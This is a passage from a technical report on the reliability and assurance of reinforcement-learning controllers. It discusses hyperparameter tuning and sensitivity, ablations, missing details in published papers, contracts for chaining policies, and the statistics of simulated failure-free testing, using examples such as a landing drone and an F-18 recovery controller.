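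The reward also has settings, and they interact with the learner's settings. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports experiments in which PPO was trained to land a simulated lunar module with many pairs of learner and reward settings. The best discount factor changed a lot with the weight on the distance reward. If engineers change the weights in the drone's landing reward, they may therefore have to retune the discount factor.

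Tuning settings one after another can work if they act on separate things. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) argues this for three weights that affect separate parts of a reward. The approach may not work for Rainbow's components, because they all affect the training of the same network.

### What an added part costs in tuning

Adkins and colleagues measure an algorithm's sensitivity as $\Phi = T - C$, where $T$ is the mean score with separate tuning for each task and $C$ is the mean score of the best shared setting. This measure can show whether a new part improves the algorithm or only increases its gain from tuning for each task.

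Suppose an algorithm scores 0.80 on hovering and 0.80 on landing with separate tuning, and 0.75 and 0.65 with the best shared setting. Then $T = 0.80$, $C = 0.70$ and $\Phi = 0.10$. With an added part, separate tuning gives 0.90 and 0.86, while the best shared setting gives 0.88 and 0.48. Then $T = 0.88$, $C = 0.68$ and $\Phi = 0.20$. An experiment with separate tuning would show a gain of 0.08, but a team that needs one setting for both tasks would lose 0.02.

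In December 2024, Adkins and colleagues published an experiment of this kind with more than 4.3 million training runs. They compared plain PPO with six variants, each of which rescales one of the signals used in learning. They tested each version on five simulated bodies that walk, hop or swim, trying five values for each of four settings, or 625 combinations. They ran each combination 200 times per body.

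None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Three of them rescale the *advantage*, PPO's estimate of how much better an action was than the average action, and all three raised both the score and sensitivity. The score rose more than sensitivity with the most common form, but less with the two forms from DreamerV3, so $C$ fell for those two. They also did worse than plain PPO when one setting was used for all five bodies. Practitioners would expect the opposite, because rescaling is supposed to make tuning easier.

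Some added components make tuning easier. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that DQN was quite sensitive to the learning rate on a simple pole-balancing task, and that adding noisy nets dramatically reduced this sensitivity. A component's effect on tuning therefore needs to be measured separately.

Adkins and colleagues also ask how many settings a team has to retune for each task to keep 95% of the score it would get by tuning all of them. For some variants, the score levelled off after three of the four settings were tuned, while for others it kept rising through the fourth. Two algorithms with the same $\Phi$ can differ in how many settings need retuning, and the one with fewer is easier to maintain.

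The experiment varied only four of PPO's 24 settings, three of them in tenfold steps, on five fairly similar tasks. $\Phi$ also depends on the chosen tasks, and adding easy ones can make an algorithm look less sensitive. The treatment of failed runs matters more for safety. The analysis dropped any combination of settings that diverged in over 10% of its runs, and scored the others by averaging only the runs that did not diverge. A combination that diverged in one of 12 runs would therefore be kept, and the failure would not affect its score.

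*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) concludes that evaluations should report more than the best configuration. It cites a 2024 finding by Dierkes and colleagues that interactions between settings can leave only a narrow region that works, even when each setting looks harmless on its own.

### Settings compared with seeds

A team with a limited budget has to divide it between trying more settings and repeating the same settings with more seeds. Omi, Bae and colleagues measured the effects of both in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026). The study covered 162,864 policies from ten algorithms and 114 datasets, and took nearly a million GPU-hours. They tried about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, training once per setting, then retrained one strong setting per pair with five seeds.

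Across the whole search, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 pairs. Excluding outlying settings lowered the share to 83%. Testing a few settings with many seeds would therefore have left the larger source of variation unexplored. Among the best quarter of settings, however, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings.

The result for the best quarter matters most to a team that has already tuned its controller. Each trial was a single run, so its score depends partly on the random seed. If scores vary no more between good settings than between seeds, much of the top-ranked setting's lead may be luck. The team should retrain several of the leading settings with new seeds before picking one. The 92% figure also depends on the breadth of the search, because a wider search includes more settings that barely work.

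Tuning also changed which algorithms looked best. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies with policies trained using the original code and the published settings or tuning advice. The algorithm IQL ranked below BCQ with the published settings but above it after tuning. On continuous control tasks, 25 to 50 trials produced most of the score improvement, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to settle. A team that chooses an algorithm from a published comparison may therefore be choosing the one that someone tuned more carefully.

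Most algorithms responded mainly to one to three settings. *ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark for tuning methods, also found that only about one or two settings per task, on average, had an importance above 10%. However, Omi and colleagues found that the important settings often changed with the dataset, which makes tuning harder. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On continuous control tasks, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ and network size for another algorithm, so tuning only the learning rate could have missed the main cause of variation.

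All these policies learned from fixed datasets of recorded behavior, and some only imitated that behavior. Seeds probably matter more when agents collect their own data during training, so the 92% figure may not hold for those agents. Omi and colleagues also scored their policies in simulators, and the scores measure return, not safety.

### Whether good settings carry over

Rainbow is an example of how closely an agent's settings can fit one test. The 2017 version learned from 200 million frames per game. Two years later, Kaiser and colleagues proposed a benchmark with only 100,000 actions per game, and their new algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on it. Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the smaller budget, and it beat SimPLe. They had it update its network at every step instead of every four, and sum ten rewards instead of three.

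*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hyperparameter choices transfer between agents, games and data budgets. The study varied 12 hyperparameters in two agents, a retuned Rainbow and a variant of DQN, on 26 Atari games with five seeds each, using a small data budget and one 100 times larger. This took about 108,000 training runs.

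Their measure ranks the values of a setting in each situation and records how far each value moves in the ranking. If the setting has $m$ values and $R_k(x)$ is the rank of value $x$ in situation $k$, the score is

$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\frac{\max_k R_k(x) - \min_k R_k(x)}{m-1}.$$

A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. If three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another, the first and last each move two places and the middle one does not move, so the score is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$.

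Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, which is encouraging but not surprising because both agents descend from DQN. Settings that worked well with one data budget mostly did not carry over to another. One of those that most needed retuning was a small constant in the Adam optimizer that few engineers would think to check, because it is there mainly to prevent numerical errors. Settings carried over least well between games. The ranking of batch sizes on Kangaroo was sometimes the exact reverse of the ranking on Gopher.

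Omi and colleagues found that reasonable default settings can carry over to new tasks, even though the best values may change from task to task. For each algorithm, they took the best 10% of trials on a group of tasks and used the median value of each setting as the new default. On 25 environments not used to choose these defaults, they raised the typical score from 0.47 to 0.70, where 1 is the level of the policy that produced the data. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults achieved about half of the possible gain.

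Tests of whether a physical controller copes with change can use a new simulator or a modified machine. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained policies in one physics simulator and tested them in another. The learning rate and the discount factor most affected how much performance the policies lost. The effect was large for a simulated running body and small for a balancing pendulum. Engineers could therefore use a second simulator to choose between settings that do equally well in the first.

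*Tune to Learn* (2026) examines the gains of the conventional controller that carries out a robot policy's commands. The gains determine how stiffly the robot follows a command, so changing them changes the task the policy has to learn. The experimenters retuned the learner's settings for each choice of gains, with 50 trials per choice, to avoid blaming the gains for results caused by poor settings. The landing drone also sends its commands to a conventional flight controller, so adjusting that controller could require a new search for the learner's settings.

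### What removing a part can show

Researchers usually study an agent's components through *ablation*, in which they remove one part, retrain the agent and compare the scores. Hessel and colleagues did this for each of Rainbow's six additions on 57 Atari games. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered most. On 53 of the games, the full agent did better than both the version without prioritised replay and the version without multi-step learning. Removing distributional learning made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but the reduced agent then fell behind, so a shorter experiment would have missed the component's contribution.

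Removing double Q-learning or dueling networks from Rainbow hardly changed the median score, although both helped on some games and hurt on others. Double Q-learning is meant to prevent overestimates of the return. Hessel and colleagues suggest that it seemed to matter so little because Rainbow's distributional part can only represent returns between −10 and 10. Actual returns were often higher, so the agent underestimated them even without double Q-learning. With a wider range, double Q-learning might matter more. The ablation therefore measured its value only for this range.

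An ablation can go badly wrong when two parts do the same job. Suppose an agent scores 90 with parts A and B, 90 with either one alone and 50 with neither. Removing A costs nothing and removing B costs nothing, so a careless reader might remove both and lose 40 points. Statisticians measure the interaction as

$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0,$$

where $S_0$ is the score with neither part. Here it is $90 - 90 - 90 + 50 = -40$. An ablation that removes one part at a time never measures $S_0$, so it cannot detect the interaction.

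Obando-Ceron and Castro removed components from Rainbow and added each one on its own to DQN, testing the agents on four small control tasks and five miniature Atari games. The full combination was still the best choice overall. But adding only distributional learning to DQN made it worse on some tasks, and removing distributional learning from Rainbow sometimes improved the score. On the lunar landing task, however, good performance seemed to require distributional learning. They ran the control tasks 100 times per agent because the confidence intervals from ten runs were too wide to support any conclusion.

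Including or leaving out each of six parts gives $2^6 = 64$ combinations, of which Rainbow and its six reduced versions cover seven. Factorial designs can cover the rest more efficiently. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of software agents with four optional components, built its ablation around eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between two components could not distort the estimate of any single component's effect. For six parts, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to do the same, while separating all the pairwise interactions from one another takes 32.

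The settings can also bias an ablation. Hessel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all versions of Rainbow, so a reduced version may have scored worse partly because that rate suited the full agent. Obando-Ceron and Castro searched over learning rates for each version, which is fairer but needs more runs.

An ablation can miss a component's purpose if it uses the wrong score. In Yuan's dose-finding simulations, removing the penalty for side effects raised accuracy slightly but doubled overdosing. Measured by accuracy alone, removing the penalty would have looked like an improvement. For a safety-critical controller, researchers should count safety violations as well as score performance for each reduced version.

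### What published papers leave out

An assessor can use published experiments only if the papers report the settings and the number of runs. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked whether 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 report these. The papers apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity tasks such as defending a computer network. Two reviewers rated each paper independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

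| What the paper should report | Absent | Partial | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters and network design | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Variation over several training runs | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 19 |

In 45 of the 66 papers, a reader would have to guess at least some of the settings. The review lists random seeds among the details that papers often omit but does not count them separately. The share of papers with missing settings may be higher in the field as a whole, because the review selected papers that were from leading venues or had many citations, and it decided unclear cases in the papers' favor. It did not cover controllers of physical machines, where reporting practices may differ.

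McFadden and colleagues also showed how much it can matter when a paper names the algorithm but leaves out a setting. They trained four versions of PPO to defend a simulated network of 13 computers, running each version 20 times. One version used a software library's default settings, and the other three each changed one setting, either the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping limit (which restricts the size of PPO's updates). After 2.5 million steps, the versions' scores differed drastically. The default version and the one with a different clipping limit had levelled off, while the other two were still improving.

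### Settings as part of the design

For assurance, the settings are as much a part of the controller's design as the code. A safety claim about "PPO" or "Rainbow" means little, because each name covers millions of possible training procedures. The design record should contain every setting, including those left at a library's default, as well as the network design, the training length and the software versions. It should also describe the search for those settings, including the ranges, the number of trials, the selection rule and the trials that failed. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025), for instance, notes that some combinations produced invalid numbers and stopped early. An assessor would want to know how close such combinations are to the chosen one.

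The search can also weaken the evidence from later tests. If engineers choose settings by their results on the certification scenarios, those scenarios become part of the training procedure, even if no policy trained on them. The problem is the same as choosing the best of 20 seeds, but a search may involve far more candidates. If each policy fails in 3% of landings, the chance that at least one completes 100 test landings without a failure is 62% for 20 policies and over 99.99% for 200.

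A team can also weaken a certification test gradually, by failing it, adjusting a setting, retraining and trying again until it passes. Each attempt makes an eventual pass weaker evidence of reliability, so the assessor needs to know how many there were. The test also needs scenarios that were not used to choose the settings, because new seeds alone do not solve the problem. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) tuned its methods with four seeds and reported results from 12 new ones, which removes the luck of the tuning seeds, but two of the five tasks in each group's final results had also been used for tuning.

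*Position* (2026) raises a further objection to tuning in simulators. An engineer can reset a simulator after each trial and erase the consequences of failure, but this is impossible when an agent has to learn on a real machine. If such an agent needed 50 attempts in simulation to find its settings, its final learning curve does not show the losses that learning on the real machine would involve. The objection is weaker for a frozen policy that learned entirely in simulation, since the failed trials harmed no one, but the chosen settings may still suit the simulator better than the aircraft.

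The width of the range of good settings also matters. If the drone's training works with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, a slightly wrong choice does little harm. If it works only between 0.0003 and 0.0004, a corrected wind model or a heavier payload could shift the range away from the chosen value, and the next training run may fail with settings that worked before. A narrow range does not imply that the policy already in the aircraft is brittle, because the learning rate has no role once training ends.

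A change to the simulator or the aircraft can therefore mean a new search for settings as well as a new policy. If 25 to 50 trials are enough to find the settings, and the team again wants 59 successful runs to support a 95% success rate, the change requires 84 to 109 training runs before testing of the new frozen policy begins.

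## How reliability combines when several learned policies are joined

A task that relies on several learned policies usually fails if any one of them fails. If three policies run in sequence and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, as Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) note in *Factory*, a paper on simulated robotic assembly.

Five policies used in sequence must each succeed about 99.98% of the time to complete 99.9% of flights, since $0.9998^5 \approx 0.999$. Each can therefore fail only about once in 5,000 flights, while a single policy for the whole flight could fail once in 1,000.

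### Why separate tests can mislead

The multiplication works only with the right rates. If a task has $m$ steps, its probability of success is

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that step $j$ succeeds when all the steps before it have succeeded. The steps need not be independent, as Wang (2026) points out in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*. But each rate has to come from the states in which the earlier policies actually leave the system. Engineers often test a policy from starting states of their own choosing, which can give a different rate.

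Suppose the drone's landing policy succeeds in 99% of tests that start at random speeds up to 0.5 m/s, but in only 90% of those that start close to 0.5 m/s. If the approach policy always arrives at close to 0.5 m/s, the landing policy's success rate in flight is 90%.

Narang and colleagues used PPO to train three policies for a simulated arm that picks up a nut, places it on a bolt and screws it down. Alone, the policies succeeded in 100%, 98.4% and 85.6% of attempts. The product of these rates is 84.2%, but in sequence the policies completed the task in only 74.2% of attempts, even though each policy's starting states in training covered the range of its predecessor's final states. A policy may still do worse in the parts of that range where its predecessor ends most often.

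The loss can be much larger. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, studied chains of three household skills, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bowl in a cabinet. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average from their usual starting states, which would suggest about 49% for a chain of three. But 88.5% of attempts completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three, so the second skill succeeded in only about 39% of the attempts that reached it, and the third in about 22%. These policies learned by imitation, and the researchers had picked ten chains that did especially badly. Over the full benchmark, one handover between skills reduced the success rate by 45% on average.

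To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues waited until a skill stalled and then moved parts of the simulated scene back to their usual starting positions.

| What they moved back | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Robot arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects that the next skill does not handle | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The object the next skill had to handle was usually within about 1 cm of its expected place. Most of the harm came from things the skill did not handle, such as a drawer an earlier skill had left open. A handover check that covered only the arm and the bowl being handled would have missed the problem.

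A handover can also fail because the earlier policy's goal is too loose. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that stops driving as soon as it sees a can, although the can is still out of reach. When started from saved states, most of the simulated robot's skills succeeded in 77% to 100% of attempts. When the same networks ran in sequence, the robot completed on average only 19.5% of the steps in its plans. The samples were small, and these policies also learned by imitation.

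Rui and colleagues propose checking at each handover whether the previous skill reached its goal and whether the next skill can start from there. When they required the robot to stop within arm's reach, the check caught 12 more bad handovers and the robot completed the plan for one more task. Most of the remaining failures were control errors, which a stricter check cannot fix.

### Contracts between policies

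Engineers can try to define the handovers before training. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, proposed a method for this, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* extended it to policies that observe only part of the state. Each policy's specification works like a contract. Besides the starting states (the entry set $I$), the stopping states (the exit set $F$) and the time limit, it includes a minimum success probability $p$. If $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that the policy reaches $F$ in time from state $s$, the contract requires

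$$\sigma(s) \ge p \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } I.$$

Two policies can run in sequence only if every exit state of the earlier one is an entry state of the later one.

The method next builds a high-level model of the task in which each handover set is a state. Running a policy leads to its exit set with probability $p$ and to a failure state with probability $1-p$. Standard planning methods can find the best sequence of policies in this model and calculate its probability of success.

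Neary and colleagues prove that if every policy meets its contract, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. The proof follows the chain one handover at a time. Suppose the first policy reaches the handover set with probability at least $p_1$, and let $\alpha(s)$ be the share of those arrivals that end in state $s$. The second policy's conditional success rate is then an average of $\sigma(s)$ over the arrivals, and an average cannot be below the smallest value:

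$$\sum_s \alpha(s)\,\sigma(s) \ge p_2.$$

Both steps therefore succeed with probability at least $p_1 p_2$, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. This bound doesn't require knowing $\alpha$, because the contract holds from every entry state. If the approach policy's contract guarantees a success probability of at least 0.99 and the landing policy's guarantees at least 0.98, the drone completes at least 97% of flights.

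The method can also revise contracts that a policy fails to meet. Neary and colleagues tested this in a simulated labyrinth with lava in some rooms, where the whole system had to reach the goal with probability 0.95. Their program looked for the least demanding set of contracts that would achieve this, then trained the policies with PPO. It started with the shortest route, which ran past the lava and needed four policies. Each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. One policy had to cross its room with probability 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps.

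The program then set 0.88 as the highest success rate this policy could achieve. Even if the other three policies never failed, the route would succeed at most 88% of the time, so the program switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. This route needed five policies, each with a contract for 0.99 ($0.99^5 = 0.951$), and the finished system met the requirement. If no route had been good enough, the designer would have had to relax the requirement, allow more training or divide the task differently.

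### Whether the contracts hold

The proof is sound, but its conditions are hard to check. Neary and colleagues estimated each policy's success rate from 300 attempts that started in randomly chosen entry states. This measures the average success rate over entry states, but the proof requires the minimum. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time from 95% of its entry states and 50% of the time from the rest, its average is still about 97%. An earlier policy that always hands over in one of the less reliable states would reduce the step's success rate to 50%.

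The estimate also has a sampling error. Neary and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on such errors. For 300 attempts and 95% confidence, it gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 300}} = 0.07.$$

An observed rate of 99% would therefore support a claim of only about 92%, and that claim would still be about the average. The paper acknowledges that its estimates of the minimum are rough, especially in a version of the labyrinth where a ball rolls freely and each policy has infinitely many entry states. In the original labyrinth, however, the whole system's predicted success closely matched its measured success.

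The entry set must also describe everything that matters at a handover. In the rolling-ball labyrinth, the ball's position and velocity are the complete state, so a rule such as "within 0.5 m of this point and no faster than 0.5 m/s" omits nothing. A drone's chances of success also depend on the wind and the motion of the deck. If its contract covers only position and speed, it has to hold in the worst wind and deck motion in the operating domain, which tests in calm air cannot establish. Leaving out the open drawers in Wagh and colleagues' experiment was the same kind of omission.

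Finally, something must detect when the system reaches the exit set. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* assumes a mechanism for this. On a real drone, the mechanism would rely on noisy sensors and could trigger the handover too early.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) extends contracts to teams of learned agents, again with a required success probability and a time limit for each step. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification tool for systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract if the contract's assumption implies its guarantee, so any run in which the assumption is false satisfies the contract automatically. If the assumption holds in 10% of runs and the guarantee holds in half of those, 95% of runs satisfy the contract, although the conditional success rate is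 only 50%. An assessor who sees the 95% should also check how often the assumption held.

### A chain compared with a single policy

In November 2026, *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* reported an experiment comparing a chain of policies with one policy for the whole task. A simulated robot arm had to reach a cube, grasp it and lift it 10 cm. The experimenters trained three SAC policies in order, starting each later policy from stored states in which the previous one had succeeded. They did this with 15 seeds and tested each of the 15 resulting chains on the same 30 cube positions, for a total of 450 attempts.

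| Step | Success alone | Attempts that got this far | Failures at this step | Success inside the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.8% | 450 | 20 | 95.6% |
| Grasp | 94.0% | 430 | 38 | 91.2% |
| Lift | 98.7% | 392 | 6 | 98.5% |

The conditional rates in the last column multiply to 0.858, which is the share of attempts that succeeded (386 of 450). The rates for the policies tested alone multiply to 0.907, about five points too high. Part of this gap must have a cause other than the handovers, such as different cube positions in the two tests, because reaching had a lower rate inside the chain even though it is the first step. Training each policy on its predecessor's real final states seems to have kept the losses at the handovers small.

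The single SAC policy, also trained with 15 seeds, succeeded in 91.4% of attempts on average, compared with 85.8% for the chain. But its results varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points compared with 10.3. The worst single policy never succeeded, while the worst chain succeeded in 66.7% of attempts.

A team that can spot and discard a bad run may still prefer the single policy, because only one of its 15 runs failed completely and the other 14 averaged about 98%. The chain has the advantage when training runs are too expensive to repeat or bad policies are hard to recognise. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the chain had a separate reward for each step and a scripted routine for closing the gripper.

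### Why later steps get fewer tests

A test of the whole task provides less evidence about each successive step, because some attempts fail before they get there. The probability of reaching step $j$ is

$$R_j = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{j-1},$$

so $n$ attempts at the whole task include only about $n R_j$ tests of step $j$. Wang combines this with the effect of an improvement. If engineers raise the success rate of step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$ and nothing else changes, the success rate of the whole task rises by

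$$\Delta S = R_j \times \Delta p_j \times p_{j+1} \times \dots \times p_m.$$

The table applies both formulas to an invented drone mission early in its development, with 100 test flights.

| Step | Conditional success rate | Flights that reach it | Rise in overall success if the rate rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | 0.80 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| Find the ship | 0.50 | 80 | 4.9 points |
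| Approach | 0.75 | 40 | 3.2 points |
| Align with the deck | 0.90 | 30 | 2.7 points |
| Land | 0.90 | 27 | 2.7 points |

About 24 of the 100 flights succeed. Landing is the most dangerous step, but the team observes it only 27 times. Even if all 27 landings succeeded, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the landing success rate is at least about 89%. Perfecting the landing policy would raise overall success from 24.3% to 27%, a difference too small to detect reliably with another 100 flights.

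Wang encountered this problem with a simulated kitchen robot. AI agents wrote and revised the robot's skills over 123 rounds, so most of the skills were programs, but reliability combines the same way for learned policies. The main task was to put two condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. More than half of the attempts failed at the first step, and almost none got past the fourth. One improved grasping skill won repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

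Engineers can get more evidence by saving simulator states partway through the task and starting tests of the later steps from those states. The states have to come from real handovers between policies, and the team needs to collect them again whenever an earlier policy changes. Tidy, hand-picked states could produce the same misleadingly high rates that Rui and colleagues found in their separate tests.

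### How seeds multiply

Run-to-run variation affects each policy in a chain. If a team trains each of five policies with five seeds, it can build $5^5 = 3{,}125$ different systems by choosing one run of each policy. If one of the five runs of each policy is bad, only $4^5 = 1{,}024$ of those systems, or 33%, contain no bad policy.

Testing the 25 policies separately can identify the bad ones, but two good policies may still not work together. There are 25 pairs at each of the four handovers, so the team would have 100 pairs to test. Testing pairs might still miss some failures, because an object that the first policy moves can get in the way of the third. Contracts would reduce the problem to 25 tests. If all 25 policies meet their contracts, the proof covers all 3,125 systems.

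Retraining one policy in a finished system causes the same problem. The new policy may reach the same exit set but arrive in a different part of it. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, compared eight policies trained for the same task with different seeds and found that they agreed on 51.4% of actions in new states, no better than chance. The next policy may therefore succeed less often, even though its parameters have not changed. A contract that holds from every entry state would still apply, as would some mathematical certificates, but a success rate measured with the old handovers would not.

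Later policies may also need retraining if they learned from their predecessors' final states. Narang and colleagues warn that this method does not scale to long sequences, because each policy can be trained only after all the earlier ones have been trained and tested.

### The case for and against splitting a task

Splitting a hard task can make it learnable. In the first labyrinth, the system with contracts needed fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single policy needed about 30 million. In the rolling-ball version, a single policy still fell short after 13 million steps. Neary and colleagues call the first comparison unfair because only the split system received the entry and exit sets. However, engineers often have such information.

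Separate policies are also easier to reuse. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* describes a new labyrinth made of familiar rooms. Without any new training, the program assembled a route from existing policies and predicted that it would meet the requirement. With the robot arm, the experimenters froze the three policies and added a fourth that placed the cube on another cube. The extended chain succeeded in 71.6% of attempts.

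Failures are easier to locate in a chain of policies. Of the 64 failures in the cube-lifting test, 38 happened during grasping, so engineers know to start there. Checks at each step can also expose lucky successes. In one task Wang used, the robot had to put an object in a sink, and most of its few successes happened because the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell in.

The greatest safety benefit of joining policies may be that the system has a chance to stop at a handover. The product rule counts all failures equally, but a drone that misses its handover point 5 m above the deck can climb and try again, while one that fails at touchdown may be destroyed. Recovery can also raise the success rate. Wagh and colleagues added a monitor that detected when a skill had stalled and a learned policy that put the scene back in order, and they also gave the later skills some extra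 training. The share of completed chains rose from 7.6% to 26.5%, compared with 12.9% when the arm only returned to its starting position and tried again.

However, a failure may appear at a later step than the one that caused it. Wang describes attempts that the evaluator recorded as failed grasps. In some, the arm had stopped short of the object, and in others, the robot had parked in the wrong place two steps earlier. Repairing one skill can also break another skill that uses it.

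Splitting the task also removes the incentive to make later stages easier. A single policy can learn to approach more slowly if that makes the landing easier, because it is also rewarded for the landing. A separately trained approach policy gets no extra reward for arriving in a better state than its exit set requires, unless the engineers add one.

Smaller tests save less than one might expect. To support a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000 complete flights without a failure. If it tests five policies separately from realistic handover states, it needs about 3,000 flawless attempts with each, because the probability that all the tests succeed is

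$$(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5)^{3000} = S^{3000}.$$

If the steps are equally long, the total flying time is the same. The team saves time when it changes one policy and repeats only that policy's tests, which is valid only if the later handovers do not change. If a policy needs its own contract for 99.98% reliability so that engineers can use it in other systems, it must complete about 15,000 attempts without a failure.

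The handover point therefore matters a great deal. A slow hover above the deck is a good choice, because the drone can measure its position and speed there and wait if either is wrong. It could not reliably do either of these things half a second before touchdown.

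## Simulation tests of one trained policy

Once engineers have frozen a policy, or a chain of policies, they can test the exact controller that will be deployed. Simulated tests cost little money and harm no one, so engineers can run many of them. They can draw the test conditions at random to estimate how often the controller fails, or search for conditions that make it fail.

### What a clean record supports

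Suppose the landing drone makes $n$ simulated landings, in conditions drawn independently from its operating domain, and never fails. If its true failure probability per landing is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, as it was for training runs. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

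The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Ten thousand landings without a failure therefore support an upper limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate. If one of the planned $n$ landings fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and if two fail, it rises to about $6.3/n$.

A policy can easily complete a test without failing if its failure rate is low for the number of trials. If a drone crashes once in 1,000 landings on average, a test of 1,000 landings will still show no crash 37% of the time.

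### A thousand simulated recoveries

*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) reports a test of this size on a controller that brings a simulated F-18 fighter back to steady flight after a loss of control. A policy trained with PPO moves the control surfaces. A conventional feedback law, sliding-mode control, adds a correction when the error in any of three controlled angles exceeds about 3°.

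The 1,000 trials started at random airspeeds from 100 to 1,500 feet per second, with angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from −10° to 60° and roll rates of up to 120° per second. The starting sideslip, pitch rate and yaw rate also varied. The controller had to bring the aircraft to a steady angle of attack of 20°.

The middle half of the trials converged on the target well before 10 seconds, and the middle 90% followed shortly afterwards. The final angle of attack was within 0.5° of the target in most trials, and the tolerance was 2°. The final errors in sideslip and bank angle were close to zero.

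Sayyed and Sinha do not report how many of their 1,000 trials failed. Their plots over time show the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out 100 trials at any moment, and a rare loss of control would be among those. However, they describe the controller as converging consistently. Even if all 1,000 trials succeeded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 0.3%, or about one failed recovery in 330.

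That could be good enough for a function an aircraft rarely needs. If a type of aircraft lost control once in a million flight hours (an invented figure), failed recoveries would add at most three accidents per billion hours. This calculation doesn't apply to a controller that flies the aircraft all the time, because its failures could cause an accident in any flight hour.

The 0.3% also applies only to the conditions in the trials. Sayyed and Sinha varied the aircraft's mass, aerodynamics and wind during training, but varied only the starting conditions in these trials. They drew those evenly from wide ranges, which may not match how often real aircraft get into each condition. They report the three angles for these trials but not the height lost, although an aircraft will crash if it needs more height to recover than it has. The policy came from a single training run. The trials tested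 it together with the feedback law, so they don't measure the failure rate of the policy alone.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a controller in continuous use, the natural measure is failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the same reasoning as before gives a required test time of

$$T \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

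Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that critical systems in civil transport aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Testing alone could support a claim to meet this requirement only after 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure.

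In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion from a slightly stricter requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

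Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as its programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only long testing after the repair can rule this out. The problem is worse for a learned policy, because retraining can change its behavior everywhere, not just where it failed.

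Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

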